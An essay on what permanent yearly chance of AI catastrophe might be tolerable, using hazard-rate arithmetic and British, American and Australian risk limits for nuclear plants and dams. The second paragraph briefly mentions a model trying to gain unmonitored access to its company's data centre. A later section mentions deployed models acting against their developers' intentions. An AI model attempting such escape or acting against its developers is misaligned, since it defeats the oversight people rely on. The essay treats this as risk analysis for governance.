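# What yearly chance of AI catastrophe could be accepted permanently?

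## The question and the arithmetic of a yearly risk

Societies keep many technologies that they cannot make completely safe. A nuclear power station, a large dam or a chemical works has some chance of a disastrous accident every year, and regulators in several countries have set numerical limits on that chance. Advanced artificial intelligence may become another such technology, with far more at stake. Suppose nobody finds a way to make highly capable AI fully safe, people keep using it because it is useful, and developers and governments work continually to limit its dangers. Some chance of catastrophe would then remain every year. The question is what yearly chance, if any, people could accept permanently under those conditions.

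In a *managed regime*, advanced AI stays in use indefinitely, while monitoring, safeguards and enforcement limit its dangers. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, set out parts of such a regime in *How to pace the US frontier*, its regulatory proposals from August 2026. Outside assessors would work inside the leading AI companies with the access of an employee and estimate how much risk each company will run over the coming period. Companies would keep plans ready for a training run that yields a more capable model than expected, and for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to the company's data centre. A named person would have the authority to withdraw a model that looks too dangerous. An attempt to gain such access, if caught in time, would be a *precursor*, an event that went part of the way to an accident and so gives evidence of how likely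 the accident is.

The AI Futures Project is thinking of a limited period of rapid development, but a managed regime would need similar measures every year afterwards. British nuclear regulation gives an idea of the work involved. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the licensing authority for British nuclear sites, described its system in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Operators needed the inspectors' consent to restart a reactor after a periodic shutdown. Site inspectors aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time on site. Operators had to log every unauthorised release of radioactivity, however small, and to compare ageing plants with modern safety standards if they wanted to keep running them. Every reactor eventually closes, because the regulator insists or because the next round of improvements costs too much, whereas the controls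 on AI would have to work for as long as people use it.

### A risk run once and a risk run every year

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, or standing risk, comes from being in some condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as the example: the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than by 2029. A step risk, or one-off risk, comes from a change, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes.

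The same entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the danger spikes when somebody builds the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. After that, the total risk probably stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent any others. If that is right, people face a one-time risk, and there is no permanent yearly risk to accept or refuse.

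The managed regime rests on the opposite assumption, that the danger outlasts the transition. Recent economic models allow for both possibilities. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts one hazard for every gain in capability and another for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, since a deployed model can act against its developers' intentions and has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Pausing development stops the hazard from new capability, but the hazard from existing models continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) splits the total danger of unrestrained development equally between the two hazards in its baseline, and assumes that the hazard from existing models falls during a pause as safety research accumulates. The equal split is a calibration choice and has not been measured. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential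 Risk and Growth*, make the general point that standing still is not safe if any risky technology already exists.

If developers keep training stronger models every year, the one-off risks recur too and belong in the yearly figure.

A small risk that recurs every year can eventually add up to more than a much larger one-off risk. Facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year for 105 years is about as dangerous as facing a 10% chance once.

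### What a constant yearly risk adds up to

The *hazard rate* is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Call it r, and suppose it never changes. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and the chance of getting through T years is

(1 − r)^T ≈ e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718 and the approximation is good as long as r is small. The average wait for the catastrophe is 1/r years.

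| Hazard rate (r) | Average wait | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 36.6% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the odds depend only on the product of r and T. Cutting the yearly risk tenfold gives ten times as many years at the same odds. A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires r to be about 1 in 9,500, and the same chance over 10,000 years requires about 1 in 95,000.

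*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a constant hazard rate is the simplest model in survival analysis. The same model describes radioactive decay, in which an atom's chance of decaying does not depend on its age. Under this model, five centuries without a catastrophe would leave the next year's risk unchanged. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years, but the chance of lasting that long is only 37%, and the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50% after 693 years.

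No row of the table ever levels off. With any constant r above zero, the chance of survival goes to zero as the years mount up, and only a hazard rate that keeps falling fast enough escapes this. (Hence the philosopher Toby Ord's term *existential security*, for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.)

Writers on the subject often quote risks per century. Dividing by 100 converts a 10% risk per century to 1 in 1,000 a year, which is slightly too low. The correct constant yearly risk, r, satisfies (1 − r)^100 = 0.9, which gives about 1 in 950. The error grows with the risk. A 75% risk per century is about 1 in 73 a year, but simple division gives 1 in 133. The AI figures in circulation are also cumulative, not yearly. Those collected in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) range from survey medians of 5 to 10%, through 25% by 2100, to 75% over a single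 burst of full-speed development.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a limit on r from a track record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At a constant 1 in 14,000, the species would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting this long, and at 1 in 87,000 about one chance in ten. Advanced AI has no comparable track record from which to estimate such a limit.

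### The regulators' vocabulary

The arithmetic doesn't determine which r to put up with. Regulators have terms for discussing that, many of them from HSE's work on nuclear power. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. A *tolerable risk* is one that people live with to get a benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. People living beside a nuclear power station tolerate its risk in this sense if they want the electricity and expect inspectors to keep pressing the operator. A *broadly acceptable risk* is low enough that regulators don't ask for further costly reductions. For a single person, HSE sets that limit at about a 1 in a million chance of death a year, roughly the risk of electrocution at home.

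A tolerable risk must still be made *ALARP*, "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. According to HSE, the key British case is *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, and it weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

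*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that the hazard kills one particular person, usually the most exposed. The choice of person matters. HSE calls it meaningless to say that the average Briton has a 1 in 20 million chance of dying while hang-gliding, when people who hang-glide run a risk of about 1 in 670 a year. *Societal risk* is the yearly chance of accidents that kill many people, judged as a harm to society. By HSE's count, chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths happened somewhere in the world about once every four years. An *F-N line* is a limit, drawn on a graph, on the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives one point on such a line, treating an accident with 50 or more deaths at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

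A hazard that threatens everyone can pose a very low risk to each person and still be a serious risk to society. A 1 in a million yearly chance of human extinction gives each person a 1 in a million yearly risk of dying that way, which is HSE's upper limit for broadly acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. A hazard that killed 8,000 scattered people every year, and never more, would produce the same two figures if everyone were equally exposed, but hardly anybody would regard the two hazards as equally bad. HSE observed, about far smaller accidents, that people are more concerned by one event that kills many people than by the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident also disrupts society and raises questions of public accountability. So a very low individual risk is not enough to show that a yearly chance of extinction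 is acceptable.

### What a yearly figure has to specify

Under HSE's stricter definition, a risk is the probability that a specified event will happen in a specified period, and no single number can express it. An AI risk of "1 in 10,000 a year" is likewise incomplete until its author states how large the harm is, whether the figure covers one system or the whole world, and how long the risk will last.

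A *civilization-scale catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity or destroys organized society. Human extinction is the extreme case and is much harder to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Forecasters therefore consider extinction much less likely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which one group put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%, while another group gave 20% and 6%.

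An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, such as lasting subjection to AI systems with everybody still alive. Authors also set different minimum thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts several million deaths as catastrophic, which is a thousandth of humanity or less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that estimates with different endpoints or time horizons cannot be combined directly, but a lot of public argument about AI risk ignores this.

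The arithmetic also depends on whether anyone survives. The formula above covers only the first catastrophe, and extinction can happen only once. A society that rebuilt after a lesser catastrophe and returned to the same regime would face the danger again. At 1 in 1,000 a year, it could expect about ten such catastrophes in 10,000 years, ignoring the time spent rebuilding.

A yearly risk can differ by orders of magnitude depending on what it covers. HSE considered the combined risk from all the reactors in a national programme as well as the risk from each one, because any of them could fail. Britain had about 35 power reactors in 1992. If each had had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a large release, the country's yearly chance would have been about 1 in 2,900. For AI, the risk could be stated for a model, a company, a country or the world.

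Adding up the risks from each unit also assumes that the units fail separately, which is doubtful for AI. HSE cited experiments in which programmers working independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. Copies of one model share all their flaws. If every copy failed together, the yearly chance of failure would be closer to that of a single copy, but all the copies would cause harm at once.

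Risk limits are most misleading when readers overlook how long they apply. The AI Futures Project offers, as a worked example, a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, assuming three leading companies and a limited period of rapid development. The Project concedes that this is enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. At that limit, an aircraft flying continuously would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophic failure each year. Three companies at the 1% cap would have a combined risk of about 30% over one year and 97% over ten. A government might conceivably defend such a cap for a short emergency, but allowing that risk permanently would make a catastrophe almost certain.

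A managed regime has no planned end, so the formula has no natural value for T, and whoever proposes a yearly limit has to say what horizon they are using to judge it. At 1 in 10,000 a year, people alive today would very probably never see the catastrophe, but it would more likely than not happen within 10,000 years.

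## Nuclear power stations: limits for one person and for society

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is also the most that British regulators think any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant. HSE derived that figure in its document on the tolerability of nuclear risk, which grew out of two public inquiries. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported in 1986 on plans for the Sizewell B reactor, thought that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion, but that the public had too little information to judge. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines, which it did in 1988. It revised them in 1992, after Michael Barnes QC had examined plans for another station at Hinkley Point.

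### From dangerous trades to the public

HSE started from the risks that people already ran at work. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, miners at the face and roofers were among the riskier groups, but only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced risks above that level. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the dividing line for workers. It judged a risk at that level just tolerable for a large part of a working life, and anything higher unacceptable for all but exceptional groups.

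The limit for the public is ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year. Workers know about the risks and have some choice about taking them, whereas people who live near a plant have no such choice, and some are especially susceptible to radiation. HSE thought it clear that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, but didn't calculate that factor. It remarked that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

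Barnes wanted a maximum of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large plant in any industry, and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark only for new nuclear stations, because they could broadly achieve it. That benchmark therefore depends on what engineers can build, while the limit for workers depends on the risk workers tolerate. The figure for a broadly acceptable risk is 1 in a million, because a risk that small adds so little to the ordinary risks of life that people don't change their behaviour in response, provided they get some benefit and the precautions stay in place.

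Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. HSE declined to make that a standard because the average depends on whether the operator counts contractors and staff who never work with radiation.

The limits for the public protect whoever is most at risk, and few people face a risk close to those limits. HSE estimated that most people living near a station that met its design principles would face a risk of about 1 in a million a year. A handful might face slightly more than 1 in 100,000, and the average person elsewhere in Britain would face far less than 1 in a million.

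### What society tolerates

HSE judged the risk of a large accident by picking one of considerable size and comparing it with other disasters that people take precautions against. Ideally, it would have added up every kind of harm from every possible accident, including deaths, ruined land, lost electricity and political shock, each multiplied by its probability, but nobody could do that calculation.

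One comparison was the Thames Barrier, the flood defence that protects central London. Its specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. The estimated chance of an air crash killing 500 or more people in Britain was also 1 in 1,000 a year. At Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames, safety improvements had cut the estimated chance of a major accident to about 1 in 5,000. From these cases HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest risk of a major event that society would tolerate, and that it should aim for 1 in 5,000 or better.

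The evidence for that conclusion is thin. None of the three figures is a limit that the public chose. One is a design specification, another is scaled down from the world's very limited experience of air crashes, and the third is an expert estimate of the risk left after improvements.

HSE also restricted the conclusion to risks that society has little choice but to accept, such as the flooding of London by the Thames. A country can generate electricity without nuclear power, and HSE thought society might very reasonably demand a lower order of risk where it has such a choice.

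Three further considerations affected the comparison with nuclear power. Any reactor could fail, so the relevant chance was that of an accident anywhere in the programme. A very large accident could also make land and buildings unusable for a long time. And people may dread death from radiation more than other deaths, although most of the victims would die of cancer years later. Taking all this into account, HSE chose as its reference an accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people.

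HSE then estimated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would be about as likely to cause such an accident as the Canvey installations. If the Canvey figure of 1 in 5,000 is right, each reactor's share of the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year. In the 1988 edition, HSE had put the risk from 20 reactors at roughly a tenth of Canvey's, using calculations that took little account of human error.

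The 1988 edition also set a limit for the whole programme, treating one considerable accident in 10,000 years as just tolerable. In 1992 HSE still believed there must be some maximum number of reactors, but found it difficult or impossible to specify. It didn't know how safe future designs would be, competing companies would propose stations one at a time, and the tolerable total would depend on how much society valued the electricity. It therefore decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant instead.

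### The limit for one site

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British nuclear sites, published a draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) for consultation in July 2026. Its societal limit applies to the total chance of all accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. A chance above 1 in 100,000 a year is unacceptable. Below 1 in 10 million a year, inspectors seek no further improvement. The draft is due to replace *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which has the same two figures.

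The framework has no legal status of its own, and an older plant may keep running above even the upper limit if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors should then ask for a plan to reduce the risk, and otherwise consider shutting the plant. ONR also permits temporary periods of higher risk, but not solely because they are short, and it warns inspectors about operators who keep extending them. The same warning would apply to an emergency cap on AI risk that governments kept renewing.

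A limit for each site doesn't limit the total risk. Ten sites exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000 would together have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a major accident, the figure that HSE in 1988 called just tolerable for a whole programme. A hundred sites would reach 1 in 1,000. The limit also has only one threshold, so an accident that killed 100,000 people would count the same as one that killed 100.

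A separate rule limits how many people can be exposed. *Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the population test for new reactor sites, which gives more weight to people living closer in. In unweighted terms, the test allows up to 5,000 people per square kilometre in any 30-degree slice around the reactor and up to 1,000 per square kilometre over the full circle, measured at each distance out to 30 kilometres. This reduces how many people one accident could harm, but it does not reduce the risk to the nearest resident.

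### Pressure on the limits in 2025 and 2026

In 1992 HSE observed that safety standards change partly because people's expectations rise. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), from a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), accepts HSE's framework but criticises the nuclear industry for applying it too cautiously. Its example is ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site, when the average Briton receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

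The government appointed an expert panel to define the terms of the framework for nuclear use, but excluded the framework itself and the legal dose limits from the review. It also plans to define in law when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and to let ONR weigh economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions.

In the consultation document for its new principles, ONR (2026) proposed raising the off-site dose level below which inspectors take no further interest, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. It also renamed its numerical targets "risk indicators". ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings and planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026. It did not propose changing the societal figures. So the dispute is mostly about how far below the tolerable maximum operators must reduce risk, and the maximum has not changed.

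A similar argument is under way in the United States. According to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025), a report by Idaho National Laboratory recommended keeping the yearly dose limit for workers but dropping the requirement that doses below it be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP. The laboratory also suggested that regulators consider doubling the limit later. These proposals cover exposure at work and would not change the American goals for reactor accidents.

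### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted those goals in a 1986 policy statement. It set them as proportions of existing risks, whereas HSE set absolute limits. For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, the first goal was about 1 in 2 million a year and the second about 1 in 500,000.

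These are much lower than the British limit of 1 in 10,000, but they are aims rather than limits, so it is fairer to compare them with the 1 in a million that HSE considers broadly acceptable.

Engineers can't easily calculate cancer risks for every design decision, so the Commission uses two simpler measures. The chance of severe damage to a reactor core should be below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), and the chance of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate should be below about 1 in 100,000. The 1986 statement had suggested a limit of 1 in a million for any large release, but the Commission's staff later concluded that this was stricter than the health goals required.

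The Commission also set a goal for society that the risk from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than the risk from other ways of generating electricity, but it gave no separate number for this goal. Both of its numerical health goals are averages for people living nearby, so a plant beside a large town can meet them as easily as one in a sparsely populated area.

### The accident record

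Designers estimate the chance of an accident by tracing how it could happen and multiplying the probabilities of the failures involved. In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. The chance of both failing is then 1 in 10 million a year, provided that whatever stops the pumps does not also affect the shutdown system. Using this method, HSE aimed for no more than one large release in 10 million reactor-years, so far as was reasonably practicable. It cautioned against taking such figures literally. An estimate of 1 in a million means that the chance is about a hundred times smaller than risks people can judge from experience, such as dying in a car accident this year.

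The world's commercial power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have melted or destroyed the cores of large reactors: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where three cores melted.

| Event | Aim per reactor-year | Record, counting accidents | Record, counting reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
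| Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 (US) | about 1 in 6,700 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Large release | 1 in 100,000 (US, early releases); 1 in 10 million (HSE) | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |

The count excludes smaller fuel melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including them would raise the rate. The count also excludes the Windscale fire of 1957, because that reactor made plutonium for weapons. The Science and Technology Committee's *Devil's bargain?* described the fire as the most severe nuclear accident in British history.

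The record of core damage is compatible with the American figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce two accidents, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. The record of large releases is much worse. At 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of two or more is only about 2%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Commission, because its goals never applied to Soviet or Japanese reactors. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island, where the containment held most of the radioactivity.

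All three accidents involved the kinds of failure whose probability is hardest to calculate. At Three Mile Island, as HSE recounts, operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, they removed one safety device after another to carry out a test. At Fukushima, a tsunami cut off the power for cooling at several reactors at once, so a single cause produced failures whose probabilities a designer might have multiplied as if they were independent. In 1992 HSE had given a "massive inrush of seas" and a large meteorite as examples of events so unlikely that it seemed unreasonable to make a plant prove it could cope with them. That was a judgement about Britain, where large tsunamis are far rarer than in Japan, but a flood from the sea caused three of the five core losses on record.

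The record also supports counting all reactors together. If each of the roughly 400 reactors in operation met a goal of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would still be one such accident somewhere in the world about every 25 years.

### When everyone is exposed at once

Suppose a government applied the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to AI systems that could cause human extinction. Each person's risk would be just within the limit, but humanity would last only 10,000 years on average, and the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year.

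The same limit works for a power station because few people live close to it. If 1,000 people faced the maximum risk, we would expect one death among them every ten years, and people farther away would be much safer. When a hazard reaches everyone, the average person's risk is as high as the most exposed person's. Planners can't put such a hazard in a thinly populated area, and nobody can evacuate.

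A stricter individual limit would make extinction less likely, but there is no reason to think that it would be strict enough. HSE chose 1 in a million because it adds very little to the risks that each person runs anyway. A 40-year-old man in Britain at that time had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year. Humanity runs no comparable risk of dying out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the natural yearly chance of extinction at probably below 1 in 87,000. The American 0.1% rule would therefore allow a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 2 million if measured against one person's risk of accidental death, but at most about 1 in 87 million if measured against the natural risk of extinction.

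Parts of HSE's societal argument apply better to AI. Its reason for counting all the reactors in a programme also supports setting one limit for all AI companies and models together. Its demand for a lower risk where society has a choice would apply too, although one country's choice may not protect it. HSE noted that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain, whatever Britain decided about its own reactors. Similarly, a country that refused to build dangerous AI would still be exposed to other countries' systems.

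HSE's method of comparison, however, cannot be used at this scale, because the disasters it used would kill hundreds or thousands of people, and the consequences it listed, such as dealing with the emergency and losing the use of land, apply only if society survives. Its ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for a major event would allow extinction ten times as often as the individual limit does. Even the individual limit would allow extinction as often as HSE, in 1988, would have allowed one considerable accident in a national programme of reactors.

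## Dams: a limit that stops falling at very large death tolls

Some dams could kill more people than the accidents that HSE used to set its societal limit, so dam owners have had to decide how much safer those dams should be. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), American agencies in the late 1970s sorted dams into broad hazard classes and treated a dam that could kill a few people the same as one that could kill several thousand.

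The Bureau owns about 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could endanger people. Its Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976. Congress passed a safety act for the Bureau's dams in 1978, and a year later a federal committee called for research on risk analysis. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), a voluntary association of organisations and professionals, published a numerical limit in 1994, and the Bureau issued its own in 1997. Much of this work drew on HSE's.

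### The Bureau's two guidelines

The Bureau's first guideline is that a dam's estimated chance of failing should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Its second is that expected deaths, the chance of failure multiplied by the number of people a failure would kill, should be below 0.001 a year. A dam whose failure would kill ten people meets both guidelines if its chance of failing is below 1 in 10,000 a year. If a failure would kill 100 people, the chance has to be below 1 in 100,000, and if it would kill 1,000, below 1 in a million.

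The Bureau of Reclamation's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation’s Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) gives the main reasons for choosing 1 in 10,000: HSE and dam organisations already used it for individual risk, it adds little to a person's ordinary chance of dying, and it would improve on the historical record. The Bureau applied the figure to the chance that a dam fails, rather than the chance that a person dies. It therefore didn't have to identify the person most at risk, and the guideline also covers failures that kill nobody but damage public confidence.

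When Teton failed, the Bureau's record was one failure in about 10,300 dam-years of operation. That is weak evidence, because a single failure is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true yearly rate anywhere between about 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 400,000. Two surveys of American dams from the mid-1980s gave overall rates of about 1 in 7,100 and 1 in 3,800, but they included many small earth dams and some that no engineer had designed. Studies from 1998 gave a rate of about 1 in 12,500 for dams that had survived their first five years.

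So the maximum for each dam is roughly dams' past average failure rate. If all 360 of the Bureau's dams were at the guideline, one would fail about every 28 years. The *Tri Agency Risk Review* (2020) counts more than 91,000 dams in the United States in 2018, about 17% of them in the high-hazard class. If each high-hazard dam had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per year, about three would fail every two years. A past failure rate can serve as a benchmark only because the country survives the failures and can do better afterwards.

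The Bureau intended these numbers as guidelines, since the estimates depend heavily on expert judgement and different teams produce them in different ways. But its staff came to treat them as strict limits. They recommended action for dams above the line and none for dams below it, and set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. Since 2011 the Bureau has required a written case for every decision. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), a good enough case can justify leaving a dam above the line for the time being, or requiring work on one below it.

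### Where the Australian line turns flat

ANCOLD's limit for existing dams is an F-N line. The yearly chance of a failure should be below 1 in 1,000 for one or more deaths, 1 in 10,000 for ten or more, and 1 in 100,000 for 100 or more. In the 1994 edition, the line kept falling at this rate until it reached 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths, then stayed flat. In 2003, ANCOLD raised the flat part to 1 in 100,000, so the line stopped falling at 100 deaths. For new dams and major enlargements, the whole line is ten times lower.

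| People killed | Existing dams, 1994 | Existing dams, 2003 | New dams, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

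ANCOLD acknowledged that the flat part of its limit had no precedent. In a passage that the Bureau of Reclamation quotes, it said the flat part was set at the lowest risk anyone could realistically assure with present knowledge, dam technology and methods of estimating risk. It added that many old dams were built with very poor technology and could not practicably be upgraded to modern standards. Their owners would have to accept the flat limit or abandon the dam, and ANCOLD thought dams were useful enough to society to justify accepting it.

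If engineers can't tell a dam with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure from one with a 1 in 10 million chance, there isn't much point in requiring the lower figure, because nobody could check whether a dam met it. But this doesn't make the higher risk any more tolerable to the people downstream. Whether it is tolerable depends on the benefits, and ANCOLD judged the benefits of dams in general, so a dam that supplies a large city gets the same allowance as one that irrigates a few farms.

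ANCOLD replaced the 2003 edition in 2022. It describes the framework and generic guidelines as essentially those of 2003 and mentions no change to the flat part of the limit, so the limit for existing dams with the largest possible death tolls is presumably still 1 in 100,000.

### More than 1,000 deaths

In 2006 the Dams Safety Committee, then the regulator in New South Wales, instead promised to consider very carefully whether to accept the risks of any existing dam that could kill more than 1,000 people. It said that the world would see such a disaster as a catastrophe, and that the cost might force Australia's federal government to intervene. It also had little confidence in any estimate below 1 in 100,000 a year.

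Owners now report much lower figures. Under Dams Safety NSW's *Societal and individual risk rating methodology for Dams Safety Act 2015* (2022), they multiply the yearly chance of N or more deaths by N and report the highest result as the dam's societal risk rating. One dam in WaterNSW's *Annual Dams Safety Standards Reports 2025* (2025) has a rating of 0.00000169. That implies a yearly chance of at most about 1 in 590,000 that the dam fails and kills someone, well below the level at which the old committee lost confidence.

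The Bureau and the US Army Corps of Engineers, which also owns dams, adapted the New South Wales approach. Their limit sloped down to 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths. Officials judged a dam individually only if its failure could kill more than 1,000 people and the estimated chance of failure was already below 1 in a million, so this review didn't excuse any dam from the usual limits. They compared the cost of possible improvements with the risk and could involve the public if the stakes were large.

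In 2011 the Bureau of Reclamation considered two simpler rules and rejected both. The first would have removed the need to look for improvements once a dam's chance of failure was low enough. The second would have set a maximum death toll and made any dam that could kill more people unacceptable, however unlikely it was to fail. The Bureau objected that a maximum death toll might force it to close extremely valuable projects. It preferred to weigh all the relevant information in each case rather than use "uncertain risk calculations to avoid a potentially difficult decision".

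Eleven years later, the Bureau of Reclamation adopted a flat limit after all. It now keeps the guideline at 1 in a million for all dams that could kill more than 1,000 people, and it has dropped the separate category for case-by-case review. It argues that further spending on such safe dams brings diminishing returns and would take money from dams much more likely to fail. But its staff can now recommend practicable improvements to any dam, even one that already meets the guideline, and the justification for them increases with the possible death toll.

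### The flat line as a model for AI

The Bureau's argument about money makes sense for an owner with 360 dams and one budget. It is less convincing for an AI company whose most dangerous system may be by far the largest hazard it controls, since the company would have no greater hazard to spend the money on instead.

A flat limit for AI would at least reflect how little anyone can know about very small probabilities. The sloping line, if continued to eight billion deaths, would require a yearly chance far smaller than any that dam engineers claim to estimate. But a flat limit would treat very different hazards alike. An AI with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing human extinction would just meet ANCOLD's limit for existing dams, with an expected toll of 80,000 deaths a year. A dam that would kill 100 people at the same frequency has an expected toll of 0.001 deaths a year, which is 80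 million times smaller.

Nobody designed the flat line for death tolls as large as human extinction. The Army Corps' chart ends at 10,000 deaths, as does the chart in *Guidance Note on Dam Safety Management* (2024) from DEECA, which regulates dams in the Australian state of Victoria. Reaching human extinction would mean extending the line by a factor of 800,000. Even below 10,000 deaths, the evidence is limited. The Bureau of Reclamation bases its usual estimates of deaths on about 60 past floods, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city. The New South Wales committee's point about federal help, like HSE's comparisons, also assumes that society survives.

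Case-by-case review doesn't treat any single number as decisive, but it leaves the reviewers to decide what yearly chance people could accept. The Bureau can decide this for a dam because the people at risk live in one valley and most of them benefit from the reservoir. For AI, the reviewers would be deciding for everyone in the world.

A maximum death toll suits AI better than dams, because no dam failure could end humanity. Applied to AI, it would forbid any system capable of causing extinction, however small the chance. The Bureau rejected such a rule because it could deprive society of some valuable dams. The same objection applies to AI, whose benefits could be much greater.

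Setting a flat limit also means choosing who gets the benefit of the doubt when nobody can demonstrate a lower risk. Suppose the smallest chance of extinction that anyone could demonstrate were 1 in 100,000 a year, and society wanted 1 in 100 million. ANCOLD's approach would allow the hazard to continue because nobody could show anything better. A regulator could equally refuse permission for the same reason. Refusing permission for an existing dam means giving up a water supply that people already rely on, so it is much easier to refuse a dam that hasn't been built.

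### Old dams, new dams and dams awaiting repair

ANCOLD's tenfold difference between existing and new dams also applies to individual risk. For the person most at risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year from an existing dam and 1 in 100,000 from a new one. Engineers can include safety features in a new design that would be impractical to add later. When the Bureau rebuilds part of an old dam, it also tries to get the risk ten times below its own guidelines. This is partly to allow for errors in the estimate and partly because more people may move into the valley downstream, which would raise the possible death toll even if the dam didn't change. An AI model could likewise become more dangerous without changing, if people gave it control over more of what they depend on.

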